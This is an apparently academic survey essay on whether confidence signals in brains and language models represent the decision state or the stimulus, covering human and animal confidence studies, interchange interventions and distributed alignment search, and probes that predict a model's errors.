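The first-order model also produces the pattern in the top row, so that pattern alone doesn't show self-monitoring. Strong rightward motion seldom produces leftward evidence, and when it does, the evidence is usually close to zero, so confidence in the error is low.

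The effect of making a choice on confidence is more informative. Siedlecka and colleagues asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied earlier. Confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers better when people gave them after deciding rather than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two experiments in which confidence also tracked accuracy better when information about the action was available, though the predicted drop in overall confidence appeared in only one. Fleming and Daw also cite a study that used magnetic pulses to stimulate the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Confidence in correct choices rose when the stimulation matched the person's action and fell when it conflicted, while performance stayed the same.

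Even if the second-order model is right, confidence may not be a higher-order representation. X_conf is a sample of the motion, so it is about the dots. The resulting confidence is about whether the action matched the dots, much like "my answer will be wrong" in the case of M. Only an estimate of X_act would be about an internal state, and the calculation averages over X_act. A brain could learn which confidence goes with each combination of X_conf and action without representing X_act. Fleming and Daw leave open whether the brain represents X_act, since their model describes what the brain computes, not the mechanism.

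### Confidence that neglects evidence against the choice

*The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* (Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman, 2012) reports that people's confidence depended mainly on part of the evidence that influenced their choices. If confidence reflected the state of the decision, it should have depended on the same evidence. Participants watched moving dots for 700 milliseconds, chose a direction and rated their confidence. The experimenters set the difficulty so that people were right 67% of the time, and measured how motion in each direction fluctuated randomly from moment to moment. Extra motion in the chosen direction and missing motion in the other direction contributed about equally to choices, but confidence depended mainly on motion in the chosen direction. The motion influenced confidence for about 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for choices.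 A second experiment, in which people judged which of two flickering patches was brighter, gave similar results.

Suppose one image contains 3 units of evidence for a face and 1 for a house, and another contains 5 and 3. The evidence favors a face by 2 units in both cases. If confidence depends only on the evidence for the option people choose, they will be more confident about the second image, even though they are no more likely to be right.

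Confidence seems to make little use of the evidence against a choice, even when that evidence is present in the brain. In *Perceptual confidence neglects decision-incongruent evidence in the brain*, Peters, Thesen and colleagues (2017) recorded from electrodes implanted in six epilepsy patients. The patients judged whether degraded images showed faces or houses, and reported their choice and high or low confidence with a single button press. In at least half of the patients, a classifier could read the decision from the recordings from about 250 milliseconds after the image appeared, but confidence only from about 450. The team trained another classifier to estimate the neural evidence for a face and for a house on each trial. Including the evidence against the choice improved predictions of decisions, but not of confidence.

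The statistical support is modest. The difference between decisions and confidence only just reached significance (p = 0.046), and in a direct comparison, the rule that ignores contrary evidence was favored with a probability of 72.8%, where chance is 50%.

More recent work suggests the bias is less general. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalyzed nine datasets with 176 participants and found the opposite. People judged whether eight colored shapes were red or blue on average. When the average was red, confidence depended most on how blue the bluest shapes were. Boldt and colleagues attribute this to heightened sensitivity to colors near the boundary between red and blue, where the bluest shapes in a reddish set tend to lie. In a further experiment with 32 people, moving the boundary changed which colors in identical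 purple stimuli affected confidence. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024) adds that models based on evidence for the choice usually do poorly when compared with a wider range of alternatives.

The original bias may also be rational. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, suppose that people consider more possibilities than the experimenter offers. Someone who must choose between a face and a house may also wonder whether she is seeing a car or a tree. If x_a is the evidence for the chosen option and μ measures how sensitive the observer is, the ideal confidence is

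c = e^(μx_a) / (e^(μx₁) + e^(μx₂) + … + e^(μx_k)).

With two options, confidence depends on the difference in evidence between them, so evidence for and against the choice matters equally. If there are ten options and the nine rejected ones have equal evidence, confidence is nine times as sensitive to evidence for the chosen option as to evidence for any one of the others.

The bias suggests that confidence is not a direct readout of the balance of evidence that determines the decision. But confidence may still be about the stimulus rather than the decision, because a signal that ignores evidence against the choice may simply measure how much of something is on the screen. If people choose whichever option has more evidence, the evidence for their choice is always the larger of the two amounts, and a mechanism could select that amount without using the decision. The stimulus would then affect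 choice and confidence through separate paths.

### One system that produces the dissociations

Differences between confidence and decisions may not require two paths. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained artificial networks to classify images and to predict whether each classification was correct. Like people, the networks were more confident about images with high contrast and high noise than about images with low contrast and low noise, although they classified both equally well.

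The bias depended on the training images. It was about five times as large when only their contrast varied as in the standard training, where both contrast and noise varied. The bias reversed when only the noise varied, and disappeared when the ratio of contrast to noise was constant. The networks had learned to rely on whatever predicted their accuracy during training.

In networks that chose between two digits, the last hidden layer contained essentially one decision variable. Activity along one direction in the layer predicted the choice, and activity along another, which roughly equaled the absolute value of the first, predicted confidence. This is close to Fleming and Daw's first-order model, in which the sign of the decision variable, X_act, gives the choice and its size gives the confidence.

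Webb and colleagues then applied the analysis used on the epilepsy patients' recordings to their own networks. When they decoded evidence from all the layers together, decisions and confidence appeared to depend on different variables, much as they had in the patients. But the balance of evidence better predicted both when they used only the last hidden layer. Recordings from across the brain could therefore make a single decision variable look like two.

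The result weakens the case for a separate confidence system, but training statistics can't fully explain the bias. Kozyra and colleagues point to a study in which people showed the reverse bias when they had to report the lower-valued of two items. People reversed their bias when the instructions changed, whereas Webb's networks would presumably need retraining.

A shared decision variable also does not imply that confidence is about the stimulus. Training rewarded the networks when their confidence output matched whether their own classifications were correct. On the consumer-based and success-based theories discussed earlier, this favors "my answer is right" as the content of the confidence output, whether the networks compute it from one variable or two.

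### Changing confidence while accuracy stays the same

Evidence from brain damage and stimulation is more causal. Fleming and Daw describe patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who performed a perceptual task as well as other people, but whose confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. In a study by Rounis and colleagues, repeated magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, had a similar effect in healthy people. Daniel Bor and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could not replicate this finding, and critics replied that Bor's team had excluded too many participants.

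These impairments are also hard to interpret. If confidence were a readout of the decision variable, noise in that readout would make confidence less accurate without affecting the choice. Webb and colleagues found this when they added noise to the last hidden layer of their networks. An intervention that raises or lowers confidence on demand would be more revealing.

Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, attempted this with brain imaging. Seventeen people first judged the direction of moving dots in a scanner while a classifier learned which patterns of activity went with high and low confidence. Ten of them then did neurofeedback training, in which they tried to enlarge a disc on a screen by changing their brain activity in any way they could. A larger disc earned them more money. They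 were not told that the disc grew when activity in their frontal and parietal regions looked more like the high-confidence pattern on two of the training days, and more like the low-confidence pattern on the other two.

Confidence moved in the intended direction in 16 of 20 cases, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. Accuracy did not change. The increases in confidence were clearer than the decreases. Participants did no better than chance when asked afterwards which kind of training had come first.

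Cortese and colleagues also found that people were more likely to be right when their decoded brain activity strongly indicated left or right motion, but the strength of this evidence had no reliable relationship with their confidence after correction for multiple tests. This suggests that confidence depends on something other than the decoded motion signal, although brain scanners measure that signal only coarsely.

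An intervention can leave accuracy unchanged and still change the decision state, however. Suppose an intervention doubled X_act on every trial. Every choice would stay the same, because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. But a person who still assumed σ was 1 would become more confident, going from 0.73 to 0.88 if X_act rose from 0.5 to 1. Cortese and colleagues argue that their participants didn't merely become readier to report high confidence, but doubling X_act would change the evidence rather than the reporting.

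In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016), Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen made the motion in a stimulus more variable without favoring either direction, and both humans and monkeys decided faster and with greater confidence. They may have mistaken the extra noise for a strong signal, as people seemed to do with the unattended patterns in Rahnev's experiment.

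### Sensory uncertainty and expected noise

Researchers can instead separate an internal state from the stimulus by holding the stimulus fixed and looking for natural variation in the brain. In *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex* (2022), Laura Geurts and colleagues asked people in a scanner to report the orientation of striped patterns and how confident they were. From activity in the visual cortex, the researchers decoded a probability distribution over orientations for each trial, with a narrower distribution indicating more precise evidence in the brain. People were more confident when the distribution was narrower, even though the physical quality of the patterns did not vary.

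Of the human results, this one comes closest to testing whether M follows spread support when the name stays the same. It suggests that confidence depends on an internal state as well as on the difficulty of the stimulus. But a relay would depend on that state too. A wide distribution might lead to low confidence whose content is "the stripes are hard to judge", which is about the stimulus.

How the brain uses sensory uncertainty is also unclear. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) found that people take this uncertainty into account when they rate their confidence, but that simple heuristics describe the ratings better than Bayes' rule does.

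Peters and Azimi Asrari suggest a more promising candidate for a higher-order representation. They propose that the brain combines an estimate of how noisy its current first-order representation is with an expectation, learned from experience, of how noisy such representations usually are. A driver who has learned that her night vision is poor might distrust a shape that looks clear on a dark road. Her expectation is about her own vision, and it could be wrong even if she sees the shape correctly.

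Fleming and Daw simulated such an error in their model. They fixed the real noise in both samples and the correlation between them, and changed only the values the model assumed for these quantities. Small changes were enough to make the model's confidence too high or too low. The same assumed values determine how much weight the model gives to its own actions.

Still, a person might become overconfident through trial and error alone, just as people might have learned the threshold in Rahnev's experiment. A change in her vision should show whether she relies on a stored estimate of noise or on a separate habit for each task, because updating the estimate could correct her confidence in many tasks at once, whereas she would have to retrain each habit.

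### Animals that decline to answer

Animals can't describe their confidence, so experimenters often infer it by letting them avoid a difficult choice. In experiments by Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen, monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a small but certain reward instead. Kiani and Shadlen recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which helps to plan eye movements. According to Webb and colleagues, a neuron fired most when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction, least when it chose the other direction, and at an intermediate rate when it took the certain reward. The firing rate therefore seemed to reflect both the monkey's decision and its confidence.

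Adam Kepecs and colleagues found neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, that seemed to track confidence more directly. The rats judged which of two odors was stronger in a mixture. Before the rats learned whether they were right, the neurons fired differently for correct choices and errors, even for the same mixture, so the firing did not simply reflect how difficult the stimulus was. But it followed the pattern that all three of Fleming and Daw's models predict, so it doesn't show that the rats monitored their own decisions.

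Singh and colleagues note that critics, especially Carruthers in 2008, offered first-order explanations of behavior that had been taken as evidence that animals monitor their own uncertainty. In his view, an animal's beliefs can be stronger or weaker without the animal having beliefs about their strength. Suppose a correct choice earns a monkey 1 unit of juice and the safe option earns 0.7. If its visual system supports "left" with a strength of 0.6, going left is worth 0.6, and the monkey only has to compare the two values to choose the safe option. The strength of its belief affects its choice, but nothing needs to represent that strength as a fact about the belief.

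Inactivating parts of the brain doesn't easily refute this reading. Fleming and Daw report that when Komura and colleagues inactivated neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, monkeys took the safe option more often but judged motion just as accurately as before. The monkeys may have lost confidence in their decisions, but anything that made the safe option more attractive or a risky choice less attractive would have the same effect.

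### Two variables and what connects them

The best of these experiments make it plausible that the brain has a confidence variable that can change somewhat independently of the decision. If so, theories that treat the two as inseparable are wrong about confidence. But one variable isn't about another just because the two can change independently. If two thermometers are in the same room and a heater is placed beside one, only that one's reading will rise, yet both measure air temperature.

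If anything, a very thorough dissociation between confidence and the decision variable makes it harder to defend the view that confidence is a higher-order representation of that variable. Confidence that had no connection with the variable would be a poor guide to it. A higher-order representation should normally track its target but sometimes misrepresent it, and the processes that use the representation should perform worse when it does.

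Some of those consumers use confidence to adjust how cautiously a person makes later decisions. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* (2019) reports that people decide more cautiously after a trial on which they think they made an error than after one on which they were confident. Caution takes time, which is worth spending if a person's recent choices were probably wrong, whether because the dots were faint or because her attention had wandered. This use of confidence favors the content "my choice was probably wrong". It would favor content about the decision variable itself only if caution helped when that variable was near zero but not when it was strong and pointed the wrong way.

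## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Neuroscientists can rarely set a brain's decision variable to a chosen value and see how confidence responds, but researchers can set any activation in a neural network. They can therefore keep a question the same, change the model's support for the candidate answers (H), and see whether the uncertainty signal (M) changes too.

### Swapping part of one run into another

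The usual method compares the network with a causal model, a small diagram of named variables with a rule for computing each one from those before it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) sets out the basic definitions. The method has five steps:

1. Write a causal model that gives the right outputs for the task.
2. Align each of its inner variables with a part of the network.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source.
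4. Run the base again, but replace the part aligned with one variable with its values from the source run. This replacement is an interchange intervention.
5. Give the variable in the causal model its source value too, and check whether the two outputs match.

If the outputs match for every variable and every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Perfect matches are rare, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy,

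IIA = (swaps on which the outputs match) / (all swaps).

Concept injection also changes activations, but an interchange intervention inserts only values that the network itself computed for another input.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It has two hidden neurons,

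h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and its output is "true" when their sum is above 1.8. The network gets all four possible inputs right. An obvious causal model stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, then combines them. Suppose we align the first variable with h₁, and take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the causal model, the swap makes both variables 1, so the output becomes "true". In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is only 1.54, so the output is still "false" and the alignment fails.

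Each neuron mixes the two inputs, but if we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate brings the sum to 1.88, and the output becomes "true", as the causal model predicts.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it by gradient descent, adjusting the rotation to make the swaps match the causal model while the network's own weights stay fixed. When the variable occupies a single direction d of length 1, the swap is

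h_new = h_base + d dᵀ(h_source − h_base).

This moves the base activation to the source's position along d without changing its components orthogonal to d. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many directions to swap.

DAS can distinguish between causal models that all give the right outputs. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to take two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs were equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. A causal model that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results reached an IIA of 100% in the network's first layer. A causal model that stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step never got above 55%, with chance at about 50%.

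### The three wirings under intervention

We can write three causal models for the birth-year question. In all of them, the obscurity of the name, X, affects the support H, and the language model answers with the best-supported year. H determines M in the chain, X determines it in the fork, and both determine it in the mixture. For the mixture, we can reuse the earlier signal that received both inputs.

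Suppose the base is a question about an obscure person whose birth year the model doesn't know, and the source is a question about the minor poet with the much-repeated biography. Replacing the base's H with the source's makes the support peaked while the name in the question stays rare. The opposite test keeps the support spread and makes the name common. The table gives the probability that M is high, which for a deterministic network is the proportion of such questions on which M is high.

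| | Chain | Fork | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name, spread support, no intervention | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rare name, support set to peaked | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Common name, support kept spread | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

If M stays high after the first swap, the network may be a fork, or the researcher may have swapped the wrong part. The model's answer helps distinguish these explanations, because the model should now give the poet's birth year if the swap moved the support. If the answer changes but M stays high, that is good evidence for the fork.

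The poet is a better source than a well-documented politician. The politician also has peaked support, but the swapped part might carry a trace of the familiar name, which would lower M even in a fork. With the poet as the source, both names are rare, so the swap carries over no difference in familiarity.

Questions with rare names and peaked support already exist, but comparing them with other rare-name questions could be misleading. Among rare names, unusual spelling might both raise M directly and make facts harder to recall. M would then tend to be higher when the support was spread, even though it never depended on the support. Swapping in H leaves the name's spelling unchanged, so it avoids mistaking this correlation for dependence.

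Swaps also produce many more informative cases. In the earlier example, only 15% of questions combined a rare name with peaked support or a common name with spread support. If researchers pair questions at random and swap H alone, half of the runs have one of these combinations. Suppose the network is a chain, and we score each causal model by how often it correctly predicts whether M is high. With random swaps, the chain model is still right about 93% of the time, but the fork model drops from about 80% to 50%. If the network were a mixture of the two, each model would score about 71%, although a poor alignment could also produce a middling score.

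### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

A swap can change M even if the network never uses H to compute M. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) demonstrates this kind of problem with a network of three hidden neurons. In one version of such a network, the output copies a number x. The first neuron holds x but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output with a weight of 2 but is always zero. The third holds x and passes it to the output with a weight of 1.

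Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and we swap along the diagonal direction between the first two neurons. The source is 4 higher on the first neuron and the same on the second, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron in the base. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped the third neuron. The swap worked by activating a dormant pathway, even though the result makes the direction look like the place where the network stores x. A fork could look like a chain in the same way if one direction happened to differ between peaked and spread support and another happened to be able to move M.

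One check is to swap only the part of the direction that connects to the output. In the example this is the second neuron, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their swaps. Their objection to the definition has merit, because a network might store a real variable along a direction even if only part of that direction affects later layers. A disconnected component therefore justifies suspicion but doesn't prove an illusion.

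The problem can also occur without a dormant pathway. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined a direction that separates sentences about men from sentences about women with one that makes the next verb singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender, and the language model had no rule linking the two. But after learning an alignment, the team could shift the verb toward the plural by swapping "gender" between sentences.

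That feature is too absurd to fool anyone, but their second case is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and a published benchmark had proposed that language models might store this carry as a variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B's activations where swaps changed the answer by ten, as swapping the carry should. But removing that subspace lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model did not rely on the subspace, since networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

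Their other diagnostic, which would be easy to apply to M, checks whether ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces the matching output. For a real feature such as subject number, ordinary singular sentences lie where the model produces singular verbs, and plural sentences lie where it produces plural ones. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. If M depends on H, ordinary questions with peaked support should already lie where M is low. The alignments in these experiments were slightly more flexible than a rotation, and plain rotations worked less well, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also find parasite features under stricter conditions.

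The method becomes useless if there is no limit on the alignment. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a sufficiently complicated alignment can match any algorithm to any network under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations, that each layer could produce every output, and that the network solves the task. If an activation preserves the whole input, the alignment can compute the desired output itself and then select an activation that produces it, even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

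The team also showed this in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must complete the sentence with "Juana". Complicated alignments reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But an alignment trained on one set of names did poorly on a different set. A test of M should likewise use new names, and researchers should repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran this control with DAS, which performed no better than chance on small random networks but did better when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because it had more random structure to exploit.

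Restricting alignments to rotations reduces the danger but can miss variables that the network stores in some other form. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although smaller networks do.

A sound alignment may not be the only one, since *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can match the same network. For example, a variable that we call "how spread the support is" might equally be "how many years have any support". To tell them apart, we would need a question on which one year has nearly all the support and a dozen others have a trace, so that the first variable would be low and the second high.

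Swaps can also create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases, in which the unusual part has no effect on behavior, from pernicious ones, in which it activates hidden pathways. In the poet example, rare names with peaked support do occur naturally, so researchers can compare the activations after a swap with those from real questions about such names.

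A further check is to swap the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that swapping one learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation does. In a small model judging a film review, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared.

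DAS also found effects at places in the network where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. So if a full swap at some place doesn't change M but swapping along a learned direction there does, that is weak evidence that M depends on the support, unless other evidence shows that two real effects cancel out in the full swap.

### Why a relay passes the test

Suppose a swap of H passes all these checks: M falls, the answer changes to the poet's birth year, and the effect holds for new names. We can then reject the fork. But M might still be a relay, a state that H causes but that is about the question.

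Suppose a network recognizes objects in photographs, with early layers that detect edges and a later layer that represents the object. If researchers take the edge detectors' activations from a run on a photograph of a bowl and swap them into a run on a photograph of a cup, the later layer may represent a bowl. A causal model with an arrow from "edges" to "object" would predict this and could have an IIA of 100%, even though the later state is still about the object rather than the edge detectors.

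A variable's name has no effect on IIA, which depends only on the variable's values and its place in the diagram. We can relabel M from "my support is spread" to "this question is hard" without changing any prediction.

M could still be about how hard the question is, even though the swap changes M and leaves the question exactly as hard as before, because signals can be wrong. After the swap in the photograph example, the network misrepresents a cup as a bowl. In the same way, if M means "this question is hard", the swap makes it misrepresent a hard question as an easy one.

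### What a higher-order variable must do

A causal model can separate the two readings if it includes more than M and its causes. We need to add a consumer, which acts on M, and an outcome, which measures how well the consumer does its job. M would then count as a higher-order variable about the support if four conditions held:

- **Dependence.** Changing H changes M while the question stays the same.
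- **Separateness.** M is a further variable, and isn't simply H or a part of it.
- **Generality.** M has the same value for equally spread support whichever years are involved.
- **Use.** The value of M that is best for the consumer depends on how spread the support is, even when the question and the correctness of the answer stay the same.

Interchange interventions can test the first three, but a result from Geiger and colleagues calls for caution about the second. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implied the second, with an IIA of 100%. A further search split this variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network had stored the two words but had no separate representation of the relation between them at that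 point. In the task with pairs of objects, the variable for equality didn't split in this way. A part of the network that seems to represent "my support is spread" might likewise contain only the support for each year, in which case it would be the same as H.

A relay fails only the condition on use. A consumer that repeats recall would meet that condition, but one that declines to answer would not. So after a successful swap, the next step is to find out which parts of the network use M, and for what.

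(Not every theory requires all four conditions. On the view that a higher-order state includes the state it is about, M could contain H and still represent it.)

### Swaps of belief and confidence

Several experiments from 2026 carry out parts of this program. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* is perhaps the most direct test of dependence. Language models learned from labeled examples in the prompt to report on their own internal belief states, and the researchers then changed those states to see whether the reports would follow. With a Llama model, the reports shifted clearly on one dataset and not at all on another, where the model gave mostly the same report with or without the intervention. The positive result counts against a pure fork, in which reports would depend only on patterns in the text, but one would expect the same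 result from a relay.

Training can produce something like a fork. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on self-reports can lead to "causal bypass", in which, as the name suggests, the report no longer depends on the internal state it describes. Training with interventions reduces the problem, as the title indicates. But according to the paper, the resulting reports are still a direct translation of the state, which one could call a probe, and don't come from a separate representation of it. They might therefore meet the dependence condition but not the separateness condition.

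In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough swaps of a confidence signal. They showed the model Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then replaced the activation at the line break just after the answer with the matching activation from another question. Swapping in an activation from a low-confidence question made a confident report less confident, and the reverse swap raised low confidence. These shifts were larger than the changes caused by swaps between two questions with similar confidence. Swaps at the next token had no such effect.

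Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether their other interventions produced unnatural activations. The changed activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means an identical direction. This is weak evidence that they were natural, because activations from different questions typically had a similarity of at least 0.998, and stronger steering reduced the similarity below that level. A better argument is that interventions at the next token changed activations by a similar amount without affecting confidence.

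The swap shows that M, the activation at the line break, helps determine the report. But it left H alone, so we can't tell from it whether M belongs to a chain or a fork. Another of their experiments is closer to a test of H. They steered or disrupted the activation just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, with no detectable effect on reported confidence. The probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer explained only 10% of the variation in confidence, and activations at the line break explained another 38%.

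Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, as in a second-order model of confidence. But that fit is a fact about the question and the answer, and a signal that doesn't depend on the state that produced the answer is unlikely to be about that state. The support might still reach the signal by another route. Reported confidence changed when the researchers stopped the line break from receiving information from the words of the answer, and those words could carry a new estimate of the support.

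The swaps also don't show what information moved from one question to the other. Kumaran and colleagues matched the questions for length, and their comparison between similar-confidence and different-confidence swaps rules out a general disturbance. But questions that leave a model with low confidence are usually harder, so the swapped activation might have carried information about the model's uncertainty in its answer or about the difficulty of the question. Either would have lowered the reported confidence.

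## Telling a hard question from an uncertain model

Swapping activations takes a lot of work, and most studies of uncertainty signals use a simpler method. They train a probe to predict whether a model's answer will be correct, using the model's activations from before it answers. Because hard questions leave models uncertain, the probe could do well by detecting only how hard the question is. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show that the activations represent the model's uncertainty.

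Suppose that, in the earlier numerical example, the model answers wrongly exactly when its support is spread. M's predictions of whether the answer will be wrong are then correct for 93% of questions in the chain and still for 80% in the fork. A researcher who saw only the 80% figure might conclude that M tracked the model's knowledge.

### Five controls

The table lists five ways to separate the two readings, with the combinations of name and support that each one relies on.

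| Control | Where the evidence comes from | Result that favors a state reading |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that sees only the input | Both mixed cells (obscure and peaked, common and spread), where the name is misleading | The model's own activations predict its errors better |
| A probe on another model's activations | Both mixed cells, mainly questions that only one of the two models gets right | The model's own activations predict its errors better |
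| Human or cross-model difficulty as a covariate | Each mixed cell, compared with equally hard questions from the unmixed cells | M follows the support when difficulty is equal |
| The same question for models that differ in knowledge | Obscure and peaked in one model, obscure and spread in the other | M is low only in the model that knows the answer |
| One model before and after it learns the fact | The question moves from obscure and spread to obscure and peaked | M falls |

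An input-only classifier shows how well one can predict whether the model's answer is right from the question alone. In the example, a classifier that predicts a wrong answer for every rare name and a right one for every common name is correct on 85% of questions. It is always wrong in the mixed cells, where the model gets a rare name right or a common name wrong. The chain's accuracy of 93% is above this 85% baseline, while the fork's 80% is below it.

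However, a signal can be less accurate than the classifier and still depend on the model's state. Suppose noise in the chain made M high for 80% of the questions with spread support and 20% of those with peaked support. M would be right on only 80% of questions, even though it responded only to the support. The classifier can therefore remove a reason to believe that a signal is about the model's state, but it can't show that the signal isn't.

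### Predicting errors from the question alone

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built a baseline of this kind in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They gave questions to sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. An encoder that small stores few facts, but its output can separate science questions from history questions. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

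There are several ways to predict errors from the question. A model may be good at some subjects and bad at others, and it can get a yes-or-no question right by luck. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers, so for certain kinds of question, correct answers are counted as errors.

On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89 and the encoder reached 0.83. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects missing from the training questions, the probe dropped to 0.70 and the encoder to 0.58. Much of the probe's original score therefore came from the subject of the question, but its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

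Part of this lead may still come from the input, because Llama often has information about how obscure a name is, which a small encoder lacks for most names. Seo and colleagues therefore probably go too far in treating the lead as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. A rougher measure, this one of H, is more informative. The team asked Llama to answer in one word and recorded the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the new subjects this scored 0.73, slightly better than the probe, so the support evidently held information about errors that the probe missed when the subject changed.

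### Predicting errors from another model

A second language model of similar size makes a stronger baseline because it recognizes obscure names about as well as the first. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the end of the question. Some probes read the model's own activations, and others read those of a different model given the same question. Both kinds were trained on the first model's record of right and wrong answers, so either could learn which subjects that model was bad at. On the full test sets, probes that read the model's own activations did not perform reliably better.

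But on about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong. A probe on one model's activations might therefore predict the other model's correctness by reading the first model's own uncertainty. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did for factual questions, but not for mathematics. This advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, which would fit a signal that depends on recalling facts.

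The advantage is small. In an analysis of four models, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on two trivia datasets, averaged over layers. The published figures imply that on one of these datasets, TriviaQA, the probes on the models' own activations scored about 0.49 to 0.57, which is close to chance.

Testing only on disagreements also exaggerates the gap. Suppose a probe perfectly predicts whether the other model will be right. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, this probe is 80% accurate overall but wrong on every disagreement. The comparison is still good evidence that activations contain some information specific to the model, but it doesn't show that this information is about support for particular answers. It could be how familiar the name in the question is to that model, which depends on its training data and can differ between models for the same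 name. Ashuach and colleagues found that names and nouns alone, without the rest of the question, accounted for a substantial part of the predictive performance on factual questions.

Training models to predict correctness directly gives similar results. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. When they saw only the question, neither predicted its own success better than the other model did. For example, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama got about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well.

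Xiao and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the records of eight models, and it judged Llama 3 70B's answers more accurately than Llama's own untrained confidence did. A separate model with a good record of a model's past answers may predict that model's reliability better than any confidence the model can express.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

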